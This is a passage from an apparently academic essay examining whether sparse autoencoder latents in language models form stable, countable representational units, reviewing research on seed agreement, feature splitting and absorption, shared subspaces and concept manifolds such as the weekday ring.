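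How much SAEs disagree also depends on how one trains them. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, overlap between seeds fell with more latents or more active latents per input, and rose with longer training. SAEs with a sparsity penalty overlapped more than those that keep the $k$ largest values. Leask and colleagues, who used a penalty, found that 94% of latents in their GPT-2 SAEs had a counterpart in another SAE of the same size. But they also used a more lenient matching rule, which required only that a latent's decoder direction have a similarity above 0.7 with some decoder direction in the other SAE, and let several latents share a counterpart.

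### Stitching a large dictionary into a small one

Leask and colleagues mainly studied dictionary size. They asked whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning units that are unique, complete and atomic. To test completeness, they developed SAE stitching, which adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, they call the latent novel, because it carries information that the smaller SAE missed. If the error rises, they call it a reconstruction latent, because the smaller SAE already captured its information, which is now included twice.

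The six-entry dictionary reconstructs a blue square, $x = b + s$, exactly with its entries for blue and square. Adding the blue-square entry from the nine-entry dictionary counts both features twice, which gives $2b + 2s$ and raises the squared error from 0 to 2. Removing the entries for blue and square would correct this, but then the dictionary couldn't reconstruct a blue circle. Leask and colleagues therefore link latents in the two SAEs that have similar directions, and swap whole linked groups at once.

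Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sort latents by cosine similarity. For GPT-2 Small, they count a latent as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE is below 0.7. The blue-square direction has a similarity of 0.707 to both blue and square, so it narrowly counts as a reconstruction latent. A compound of three perpendicular parts of equal strength would have a similarity of only 0.58 to each part, so it would count as novel although it adds nothing. The rule approximates the error test, and they report only that latents below the threshold tend to improve the reconstruction.

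In the SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE with 768. Adding these novel latents to the smaller SAE lowered its error by almost 10%. One of them was active for the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher when this latent was active than when it was inactive, compared with 0.29 higher for the larger SAE. Leask and colleagues could move step by step from 768 latents to 12,288 by adding novel latents and then swapping groups of reconstruction latents. On average, both kinds of step lowered the error.

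The smaller SAEs are therefore incomplete. This is compatible with a network having definite features, since a short list of real features would be incomplete too. The more serious challenge to the idea of definite features is that the latents in the large SAEs may not be atomic.

### Taking the latents apart

To test whether an SAE's latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. It learns to write each direction as a sum of a few directions from a shorter list. They used the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 SAE and a list of 2,304 meta-latents, about four of which were active for each direction.

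The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that start with a capital E. To test these decompositions, Leask and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of the active meta-latents and asked which of five latents they came from. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 entries, and substituting the most similar ordinary latents for them made the meta-SAE only slightly less accurate. Leask and colleagues infer that latents in large SAEs are often compositions of latents in smaller ones.

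This is good evidence that the directions have shared structure, but weaker evidence that they have parts. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the remaining 45% may include what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Even an exact decomposition of the Einstein direction wouldn't show that the network uses the parts separately. The network might have one vehicle for Einstein whose direction is close to those for Germany and science because the contents are related.

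### Splitting and absorption

A latent splits when a larger SAE replaces it with several more specific ones. Leask and colleagues cite a latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as ordinary characters. In a larger SAE, it became three latents, for letters, digits and encoded text within base64. If latents are vehicles, a letter and a digit in a base64 passage produce instances of the same vehicle when we use the small SAE to identify vehicles, but of different vehicles when we use the large one.

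In absorption, the general latent remains but stays inactive on some inputs it should cover. Barez and colleagues describe a latent for words starting with S that stays inactive on "short" because a latent for that word is active instead. The sparsity penalty can produce this, much as it favoured a single entry for blue square. If the word's latent points along the sum of the directions for initial S and for the word itself, it can reconstruct the vector alone, with a lower penalty than two active latents would incur.

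The information that "short" starts with S is still in the vector, and a linear classifier trained to detect initial S can find it. So an inactive latent doesn't show that the network has failed to represent something. Absorption also makes it unclear what the general latent represents. Its activity fits "starts with S, but isn't *short*" better than "starts with S".

The theorem on hierarchies by Peng and colleagues rules out absorption by assuming that the specific feature is sometimes stronger than the general one. When it is, a latent that points along their sum overshoots in the general direction. The general latent would need a negative value to correct this, which the theorem doesn't allow. For "short", the theorem would require the word's own feature to be sometimes stronger than the feature for initial S, and nobody knows whether that holds in a language model.

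### Latents that persist

According to the recovery principle, every sufficiently large dictionary should contain the most common atomic features. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained SAEs on about 90 million texts, doubling the number of latents from 512 up to 131,072. Latents from two SAEs could match if their decoder directions had a similarity of at least 0.7, and an algorithm paired them one to one to maximize the number of matches. A latent counted as persistent if it had a match in every larger SAE.

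In the SAEs of size 4,096, 72.6% of latents persisted for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron. When Peng and colleagues compared the latents' activations instead of their directions, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. Persistence was lower at some other sizes, including 32,768, where it was 48.5% for Gemini and 38.9% for Nemotron even though those latents needed matches in only two larger SAEs. At the larger sizes, more common latents were more likely to persist, as the recovery principle predicts.

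Some latents also reappeared when the training data changed. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on different collections of texts, some of them built from Wikipedia. Between 26% and 59% of the latents had matches in an SAE trained on a different collection. For principal component analysis, a standard method that finds perpendicular directions of greatest variation, the median match rate was 1% and the highest was 15%. The collections alone therefore don't explain why the SAEs agree.

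The most surprising prediction was that general features lost through splitting should return in still larger dictionaries. In the Gemini SAE with 512 latents, the best latent for words starting with *a* was active for 96% of those starting with *ab*. With 2,048 latents, the best one was active for only 24% of them, because another latent, whose direction mixed *a* with *ab*, was active for most of the rest instead. With 131,072, coverage returned to 95%, and *ab* also had its own latent. Across categories of words, places and living things, the two largest sizes gave the best average recovery at every level of generality.

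Peng and colleagues think that the latents in small SAEs are often "molecules", or mixtures of atomic features. One latent in the Gemini SAE of size 4,096 was active for both mathematical transforms and the Transformers films. They described its direction as a combination of latents from the largest SAE, including separate ones for the word "transform", the franchise and electrical transformers. Leask and colleagues did the reverse, building the latents of a large SAE from those of a small one. Both can succeed, and expressing one set of directions in terms of another doesn't establish which is more basic. To establish that, one would have to know which directions the rest of the network treats separately.

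### Embedding models and the choice of sparsity

Peng and colleagues' results with a different seed are quite close to Paulo and Belrose's, even though the persistence results appear to contradict Paulo and Belrose. When Peng and colleagues retrained three of their Gemini SAEs with a different seed, 91.8% of latents had a match at size 512, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768. Paulo and Belrose's SAEs on Pythia also had 32,768 latents, of which 42% recurred. The matching rule might account for some of the remaining gap, since Peng and colleagues compared only the decoders.

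As the dictionaries grew, the share of latents with a match fell, but their number rose from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856. Both trends would be expected if larger dictionaries recover more of the common atoms but also add less stable latents. In the dictionary of 32,768 latents, about 14,900 had no match. These could be rare atoms, if each run finds a different selection of them, or artefacts of training. The recovery principle gives no reason to treat any of them as a vehicle.

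Embedding models may also be a favourable case. Their vectors summarise whole texts, whereas a vector in the middle of a language model contains intermediate results that later layers will process. Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next. Neither study applied the same training method and matching rule to both kinds of model, so we can't say how much of the difference is due to the models.

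The effect of sparsity is clearer. Allowing more active latents can prevent splitting, but it can also make the dictionary less stable. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 active latents in the small SAEs instead of 32, the general feature for *a* no longer disappeared and returned. They suggest that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents. Yet the same change lowered persistence at size 4,096 from 72.6% to 58.7% for Gemini and from 69.4% to 63.6% for Nemotron.

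Other training choices also affect the share of latents that recur. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained SAEs on Pythia-70M with three seeds and added a small penalty on large weights. Under a rule much like Paulo and Belrose's, the share of live latents that recurred rose from under 2% to about 35%. But most latents died during training, and in one setting the number of live latents fell from 16,384 to 1,699. If the percentages apply there, the number of recurring latents rose from at most about 330 to about 600, so much of the increase in the share came from removing latents that didn't recur. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty works mostly by choosing a suitable dictionary size.

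### Partly random SAEs

If latents vary between runs, one could try to pick out the good SAEs by their performance on standard tests. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, examined whether such tests can tell a learned dictionary from a partly random one. They trained ordinary SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and compared them with SAEs in which they had restricted one component:

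- With a frozen decoder, the dictionary's directions were random and stayed fixed.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.
- With a frozen encoder, the patterns that determine when each latent is active were random and stayed fixed.

They measured how much of the variance in the activations each SAE explained. For probing, they chose the single latent that best indicated a property such as positive sentiment and measured how accurately it did so, where guessing gives 0.5. For editing, they replaced some of the latent values for one subject with those for another. A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that people in Paris speak French. The results for one SAE design, with about 160 active latents, were:

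| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

A language model also described the latents, and a second model used the descriptions to predict which texts would activate them. Its predictions had an accuracy of 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one.

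None of the three partly random baselines did as well as the trained SAE on every test, so Korznikov and colleagues' claim that partly random SAEs match trained ones holds only if one picks the best baseline for each test. In 30 comparisons across models, layers and designs, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance every time, and were significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20.

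The baselines are also only partly random. Descriptions and probing depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and an SAE with a frozen decoder still learns its encoder. The relevant control for these tests is therefore the frozen encoder, which did worse. Only about 30% of its latents had descriptions with an accuracy above 0.7. A soft-frozen direction can also move considerably. A vector of length one with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, so it can move a long way towards a real feature without reaching it. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, which leaves a component of 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.681, so this freedom to move doesn't fully explain the score.

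The experiment shows that an SAE can do fairly well on these tests with directions that can't closely match the network's features, so high scores are weak evidence that latents are vehicles. The scores are not evidence that trained latents are random, and Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general.

Their experiment with artificial data is easier to interpret because the true directions are known. They generated vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, which keeps exactly the $k$ largest values for each input, recovered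 43%. When all the features were equally common, it recovered 99.9%, while a design that applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs found 3 of the 3,200. The data therefore contained enough information to recover equally common features, and the other designs missed them because of how they were trained.

Korznikov and colleagues also found that decoder directions can stay close to their starting points. When one SAE was a tenth of the way through training, the similarities between its decoder directions and their random starting directions were still concentrated near 0.8, although it already explained 82% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. This closeness might be one reason seeds matter so much. It also makes agreement between SAEs with the same seed hard to interpret. Paulo and Belrose learned that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from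 one seed, so matches between them may partly reflect that common start.

### Several latents for one direction

Even a single dictionary may have more than one latent for the same thing. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined more than 600 SAEs and ranked each SAE's latents by dominance, a latent's average share of the total activation on an input. They called two latents redundant if their decoder directions had a similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent. Descriptions of dominant latents were also slightly worse at predicting their activity. The latents that contribute most to a reconstruction are therefore not the safest to count as separate units.

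Some redundant latents have similar directions but are active in different contexts, a pattern Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. In an SAE with about 65,000 latents on Pythia-160M, one latent was active around "the" and another around possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions had a similarity of 0.74, but their encoder patterns had a similarity of 0.21. In a sample of text, the first was active 316 times, the second 57 times, and both together 7 times. Zhang and Wang then added each direction to the model's activations at places where neither latent was active. Both directions made the word "aim" more likely, and their overall effects on the model's output had a similarity of 0.94.

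These two latents count as two vehicles if we type vehicles by when they occur, but as nearly the same vehicle if we type them by their effects on later processing. Shea grouped activation patterns partly because similar patterns have similar effects, and by that reasoning the SAE's dictionary contains one vehicle twice. The number of latents in an SAE would then exceed the number of vehicles, even if all the latents were stable.

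Sharding doesn't seem to explain why most of these latents fail to recur. If two training runs divided the same direction between different contexts, their latents would have similar decoder directions but dissimilar encoder patterns, and would fail Paulo and Belrose's test. But Paulo and Belrose found that encoder and decoder similarity were strongly correlated, and that when matching by encoder and matching by decoder paired a latent with different partners, both similarities were usually low. Most of the latents that didn't recur therefore seem to have had no close counterpart in the other SAE, even by decoder direction alone.

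## Subspaces and curved surfaces as alternative units

A latent with no counterpart in another SAE may still lie in a part of activation space that the other SAE covers with different directions. Two maps of the same town can similarly have grids drawn at different angles, so that no grid lines match even though the streets are in the same places. If SAEs differ like this, individual latents partly reflect a choice of coordinates, and the network's vehicles might be larger units that the latents divide up.

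### Unstable latents in a shared subspace

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents and kept the 64 largest values for each input, and only the random starting weights differed. For each latent in one SAE, they estimated a reappearance probability, the share of the other 95 SAEs that had a latent with a similar decoder direction:

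$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \; e_i \cdot e_j^{(k)} \ge 0.7\right\}$$

Here $e_i$ and $e_j^{(k)}$ are unit vectors giving the directions of the latent and of latent $j$ in SAE $k$. The average was about 0.75. About half of the latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Comparatively few were near the middle. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, almost no latents were stable, so stability reflects something the network learned.

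Stable and unstable latents also respond to different things. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of automatic descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones. One unstable latent responded to words containing "cran", such as "cranberries" and "cranium", while a stable one responded to "no longer" and similar phrases.

To find out how much each group matters, Gerasimov and colleagues set some latents to zero and put the resulting reconstruction back into GPT-2. Because unstable latents are active less often, the researchers removed four of them for every stable one. By the average frequencies they report, the removed unstable latents were active about 1.6 times as often in total as the removed stable ones. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-word predictions than removing the stable ones.

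They then asked whether the unstable latents come from the same subspace each time. (A subspace is everything reachable by adding multiples of a set of directions, such as a plane through the origin.) The subspace that best fitted the unstable directions in one SAE fitted those in other SAEs almost as well. The unstable directions were also spread over fewer dimensions, about 450 to 500 of the 768 by a measure called effective rank, compared with about 620 for equally large sets of stable directions.

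But 450 dimensions is still most of the space. A fixed subspace of that size contains, on average, 59% of the squared length of a random direction. It also can't plausibly be assigned a single content, since the latents in it respond to all kinds of word fragments. It may contain smaller subspaces that are better candidates for vehicles, but this analysis doesn't separate them.

Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial example to show how a shared subspace could make latents unstable. It has 100 features in 32 dimensions, of which eighty have their own directions and the other twenty lie in one plane. Each data vector is the sum of eight features at strength 1. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the eighty almost perfectly, but latents for the other twenty reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They propose that each SAE learns its own axes for the plane.

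This can't be the whole explanation if the matching threshold was the usual 0.7. Two directions in a plane pass that threshold when they are within about 46 degrees of each other, so an SAE with four evenly spaced latents in the plane would have a match for every direction in it. The low rate suggests that the SAEs put very few latents in the plane, or that many of the latents pointed partly out of it. The data in this example also distinguished the twenty directions, but SAE training missed them. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the individual features by taking vectors with one active unstable latent, subtracting the rest of the reconstruction, and clustering what remained. They say the example doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a language model arises this way.

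### Crowded latents recur more often

Shared subspaces could also make latents look more stable than they are. If many latents point in similar directions, another SAE is likely to have some latent within the threshold, even if it responds to something else. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tested this on Pythia-70m in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. They measured each latent's crowding as its average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. They expected isolated latents to recur more, since a crowded region should leave more freedom to choose directions.

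They found the opposite. Given one stable and one unstable latent, the stable one was more crowded about 82% of the time. Activation frequency distinguished the two only 61% of the time, and a classifier using crowding, frequency and four other statistics was right 87% of the time.

The matches also seem to be genuine. A stable latent and its match in another SAE were active on nearly the same text, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-closest latent was at most 0.03. Agreement was higher, at 0.95, in the most crowded tenth of the dictionary. So some individual latents do appear to be reproducible, even given the work on subspaces. The result doesn't cover unstable latents, which have no matches to check. Lim and colleagues also point out that their SAEs were all trained on the data in the same order, which probably makes matching easier, and that latents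 could respond to the same text without having the same effects.

### Concepts on curved surfaces

A subspace is flat and has no edges, but the activations for some concepts seem to occupy only a curved part of one. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences from templates such as "Today it's 50 degrees Fahrenheit outside", changing only the number. They used principal component analysis to plot the activations at layer 19. Temperatures lay along a line, days of the week around a ring and years along a helix. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around the bowl. Nearby points had similar meanings.

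Researchers call such surfaces manifolds, a word that Bhalla and colleagues describe as "partly convention" and "partly hope". Their working assumption is that an activation is a sum of positions on a few surfaces:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i)$$

Here $S$ is the set of surfaces in use, $m_i$ is a position on surface $i$, and $f_i$ maps that position to a point in activation space. If every surface is a ray from the origin, this reduces to the linear representation hypothesis.

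### One circle with different lists of parts

Suppose that the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius one, with Monday as day 0:

$$h_j = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi j}{7},\; \sin\frac{2\pi j}{7}\right)$$

We can describe each day by its position along two axes, so that Tuesday is (0.62, 0.78). An SAE's latents can't take negative values, so it needs four of them, one for each half of each axis. It could instead use seven latents, one pointing at each day. Both dictionaries reconstruct every day exactly. The average sparsity penalty is about $1.27\lambda$ for the half-axis latents and $\lambda$ for the one-per-day latents, so training favours the latter if the dictionary has room for them.

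The days are represented by the same points whichever dictionary we use, with Monday 0.87 from Tuesday and 1.95 from Thursday. But the dictionaries have different parts, and those parts would have different contents. In one dictionary, a half-axis is active for Sunday, Monday and Tuesday, a group with no everyday name. In the other, each latent detects a single day, so its content is obvious. The order of the week can't be read from which detectors are active, because any two days differ in the same way, with one latent going off and another coming on. It can be recovered only from the directions in the dictionary.

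Another method, introduced in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026), finds a single part. Its latents are sums of squared projections. On this circle, a latent that adds the squares of the two coordinates equals $\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta = 1$ for every day. The latent could therefore represent that the input concerns a day of the week, and the position in its plane would indicate which day.

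Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points spread around a whole circle. SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents divided the circle into progressively shorter arcs, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, as expected if each latent covers half an axis. One likely reason is that each latent has a fixed threshold, so a latent that detects a narrow arc of short vectors would also respond to a wider arc of longer ones. The parts that an SAE finds can therefore depend on whether a concept varies in strength.

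If points fill the circle, the positions of the detectors can also be arbitrary. Suppose the angle represents the time of the week, and one SAE centres its seven detectors on noon each day while another centres them on midnight. Monday at 10 a.m. and Monday at 2 p.m. then activate the same detector most strongly in the first SAE but different ones in the second. If detectors are vehicles, the two times are tokenings of the same vehicle under the first SAE but of different vehicles under the second. Yet each detector has a similarity of 0.90 to its nearest neighbours in the other SAE, so the dictionaries would count as matching under the usual threshold of 0.7.

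### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish several ways in which an SAE can represent a surface. The SAE captures the surface if one small group of latents can reconstruct every point on it, as the half-axes do for the circle. It tiles the surface if different latents cover different regions. In the cleanest kind of tiling, which they call shattering, the regions barely overlap. In dilution, many redundant latents cover overlapping regions, and no small group can reconstruct the whole surface.

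Their formal definition of capture allows no more latents than the surface's subspace has dimensions. This is too strict for a circle centred on the origin, since two latents with nonnegative values can't reach all of it. They prove that an idealised encoder captures a surface if the reconstruction is accurate, the dictionary contains $k$ latents that span the surface's $k$-dimensional subspace, and the dictionary meets the coherence condition for unique codes with $k$ active latents. But the theorem assumes that such latents exist, and training may not produce them.

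To see what training produces, Bhalla and colleagues placed 48 surfaces, including circles, spheres and helices, in a space of 128 dimensions. Each data vector was the sum of points on four of these surfaces, and the SAEs had 512 latents, of which between 3 and 25 could be active. When very few latents could be active, unrelated surfaces shared latents. When more could be active, compact groups of latents formed for individual surfaces, but when many could be, the representation became diluted. The capture score was highest at about four active latents. The surfaces span about 2.6 dimensions on average, so capturing four at once should take about ten active latents. Even the highest-scoring SAEs therefore can't have captured all the surfaces completely.

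In Llama, they found mostly dilution. For each surface, they added latents one at a time, choosing the one that explained the most remaining variation, and needed far more latents than the surface had dimensions. For years, some latents were active for one year in every ten, following the last digit, and others carried information about the decade.

Since latents for one surface may have quite different directions, Bhalla and colleagues tried to group them by when they are active. They set $s_i = 1$ if latent $i$ is active and $s_i = -1$ if it isn't, and fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

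$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\Big)$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often a latent is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if two latents tend to be active together, given the state of all the others, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. The detectors for the seven days would have negative couplings, while latents that jointly capture a surface would mostly have positive ones. Bhalla and colleagues therefore group latents by the strength of their couplings, regardless of sign.

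On the artificial data, the groups matched the known surfaces. For Llama's latents, the couplings clearly separated days, colours and temperatures, while similarity of direction did not. The method also found a group that Bhalla and colleagues hadn't looked for, about uncertainty in scientific measurements. They nevertheless call grouping after training a workaround. Exclusion alone is also weak evidence of a surface, because latents for French and German text might rarely be active together even if there were no gradual path between the two languages. Bhalla and colleagues try to rule out such cases by checking that each group's activity varies along only a few dimensions.

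### Steering along a surface

A plot can reveal a surface that the network never uses. To test whether Llama uses one, Bhalla and colleagues gave it a sentence about the temperature that ended in "which is". They moved the model's activation in small steps through the average activations for different temperatures, and the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning" changed smoothly.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared moving activations along curved and straight paths. They asked Llama questions such as what day is four days after Monday, averaged the activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. When they moved an activation along the curve, the most likely answer changed one day at a time. Moving it along a straight path made probability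 jump between days that aren't adjacent, and sometimes favoured unrelated words. They also searched for activations that would make the output change gradually from day to day, and these traced a similar curve. This second result is better evidence than the first because the search started from the network's outputs.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that predicts numbers drawn from a normal distribution. Steering in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards a mean of 700 made the predicted distribution much too wide on the way, while steering along the curve kept it close to the right width.

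None of this establishes that the weekday ring is continuous. According to *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), behaviour changes in steps along the ring, and only seven separate regions resemble the activations of ordinary inputs. The regions stayed in place when the surrounding text changed. Wurgaft and colleagues' curve doesn't rule this out, since one can draw a smooth curve through the averages of seven isolated clusters. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) warns more generally that averages may lie along a curve even if individual activations don't. Activations may never normally fall in the gaps between weekdays. Temperature is a better candidate for a continuous surface, because inputs can have intermediate values.

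### Whether a surface can be a vehicle

Strictly speaking, a vehicle is a single state within the range of possible states that a surface describes. In a mercury thermometer, the vehicle is the mercury's current height, which represents the temperature, and the tube fixes which heights are possible. Similarly, if Llama represents that today is Wednesday, the vehicle would be the activation's position on the weekday surface. The steering experiments suggest that later layers respond to such positions, so a position can meet the requirement that the system uses its vehicles.

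An exact position, however, is too specific to be a vehicle. The activation for Wednesday varies with the surrounding text, so the same point would almost never occur twice, and a vehicle that never recurs is no use in generalisations. It makes more sense to count all the points in a region as tokenings of one vehicle. If *Spokes, not a Ring* is right, the network's behaviour marks out seven such regions for weekdays, because points within a region have similar effects. This resembles Shea's proposal that vehicles are clusters, and it avoids the problem of detectors centred on noon or midnight. For temperature there may be no such boundaries. We could still say that the network represents 50 degrees by a different position than 80 degrees, but any division of the positions in between into separate vehicles would be our choice.

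The boundaries of the surfaces also depend partly on the method. Bhalla and colleagues used sentences that differed mainly in the temperature they described, so the network's activations would vary mainly with temperature whether or not the network represents it as a unit. Dooms and colleagues found that the size of the units depended on the constraints they imposed. When they required each latent to combine only a few squared projections, five dimensions were enough to describe most latents well. Without that requirement, most latents used nearly all the available dimensions.

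Surfaces can also change with the input. *Context Is King* (2026) reports that a prompt can impose a ring-shaped order on a set of concepts. Across eight models, the more clearly the ring appeared in the activations, the better the model tended to identify which concepts were adjacent (rank correlation 0.83). A concept's position relative to others may therefore be specific to one prompt, so a vehicle typed by that position might not recur in the next.

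Different SAEs agree more closely on surfaces than on latents. Bhalla and colleagues found only weak agreement between the decoder directions of different SAEs, but strong agreement between their codes for points on a given surface. Among Dooms and colleagues' autoencoders with different sparsity penalties, agreement was 15–50% for individual latents and, when the penalties were similar, more than 90% for the subspaces they spanned. Some of this agreement, however, is guaranteed because, as Bhalla and colleagues point out, an SAE that reconstructs activations accurately must preserve their arrangement, which exists before any SAE is trained.

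How much two representations agree also depends on how similarity is measured. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han et al., 2026) compares measures of similarity and shows that some are stricter than others. If the distances between points differ across two networks but keep the same order, every point has the same nearest neighbours in both, but the networks may still differ on a measure that uses the distances themselves. Two networks could therefore count as having the same weekday ring under one measure but not under another.

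Stability alone can't determine how large the units should be, because larger units tend to be more stable. The largest possible unit, the whole activation space, is the same for every SAE but is no more useful as a vehicle than Clark's whole organism. A better test of a surface's boundaries would be to move an activation along it and check what else changes. If the weekday surface is a separate unit, changing Monday to Thursday should change the model's answers about the day but not its answers about the temperature. The steering experiments mostly measured the steered concept, so they are good evidence that positions on a surface matter but much weaker evidence about where one surface ends and another begins.

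## Whether the number of content-bearing states is determinate

If we can't say what separates one vehicle from another, we may also be unable to say how many a network has. But someone who asks how many things a layer represents could mean how many features would fit in it, how many directions the network uses, how many of those directions are active at a given moment, or how many propositions the network believes. These counts can differ enormously, and doubts about one may not affect the others.

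### One layer, several numbers

Layer 8 of GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions. The packing formula given earlier implies that it has room for at least 2,200 directions if overlaps of up to 0.2 are acceptable, and for at least 32 million if overlaps of up to 0.3 are. The dictionaries that Leask and colleagues trained on this layer have between 768 and 98,304 entries, of which about 40 are active at each position.

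None of these counts is the number of directions GPT-2 uses. Leask and colleagues chose the dictionary sizes before training, a choice they call subjective. The number of active entries is also partly a choice, because it depends on the sparsity penalty. The number of directions that would fit is even less informative. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that this number grows exponentially with the number of neurons, even if a linear decoder has to read the features. A layer could therefore have room for millions of features that it never represents.

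The effective number of features, the entropy measure from *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, is meant to estimate how many features a network uses. In an early MLP of the small language model Pythia-70M, 21,000 latents were active on some input, but the effective number was 5,600. (A caption in the same paper gives about 10,000 for this layer.) The effective number is useful for comparing networks, but it isn't a count of vehicles. A layer with just two features, one of which accounted for 90% of the activation, would have an effective number of 1.4.

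Counting the active latents also doesn't give us a number of beliefs. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, looks at the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, for which four latents are noticeably active in an SAE for a one-layer model. They respond, respectively, to forms of "grow", to the ending "-ing", to words that tend to come before "me" or "myself", and to verbs about the body. The count is four only if we ignore activations too small to show up at two decimal places, and none of the four latents has a proposition as its content.

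### Thresholds, detail and bases

To count features, we need a threshold for acceptable interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* therefore measures packing by the largest number of features per dimension that a given kind of decoder can read to within a stated error. Suppose the two features from the earlier case, stored as opposites in one dimension, are each independently 1 on 5% of inputs and 0 otherwise. A decoder with a ReLU accounts for about 95% of the variance in each feature, while the best linear decoder accounts for only half. The dimension therefore carries two readable features if we accept an error of 10% of the variance and allow the ReLU, but none if we accept only 1% or insist on a linear decoder.

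Grindrod suggests that the network itself might treat weak activations as noise. That would make the threshold less arbitrary, but there might still be no single threshold, because an activation that affects one later neuron could have no effect on another.

The count also depends on the level of detail. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* compares this to measuring a coastline, which gets longer, perhaps without limit, as the ruler gets shorter. The paper tests whether feature counts behave like this by training SAEs with 32 to 1,024 latents on a network with 64 hidden neurons, which had been trained to tell whether the number of ones among certain bits was odd or even. With a sparsity penalty of at least 0.1, the effective number of features levelled off as the SAEs grew, although a penalty of 10 suppressed the features altogether. With a penalty of 0.01, the number kept rising. The paper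 takes the plateau as evidence that the SAEs were measuring the network's own structure. But if we choose the penalty because it produces a plateau, the plateau is weaker evidence that there is a definite number.

A longer list may keep the general entries of a shorter one and add specific ones, or it may replace the general entries. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs of a general latent and a more specific one in the largest Gemini dictionary they trained, including pairs that form a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. As the dictionaries grew, the number of general latents stayed roughly the same while the specific ones multiplied. By contrast, when they sorted the texts into more clusters, the clusters got smaller. If longer lists only add entries, we don't have to choose a level of detail, because we can count the features at every level. The choice matters if longer lists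 replace entries, as when nine coloured shapes replace three colours and three shapes.

Finally, several bases, or sets of directions, may be equally good. If two features always occur together but their strengths are independent, each of these bases has two directions, so the number of directions is determinate even though which two they are is not. In other cases the number also varies from basis to basis. For example, the days of the week could be represented by four latents or seven.

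### What perfect data would settle

Suppose we had every activation vector a network can produce, without noise, and a training method that always found the best dictionary. If the activations met the conditions of Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem, this would fix both the directions and their number. It would therefore settle the level of detail and the basis, provided we wanted the most efficient description. In the hierarchies Peng and colleagues also consider, the direction of a specific feature stays ambiguous, but that ambiguity doesn't affect the number of features.

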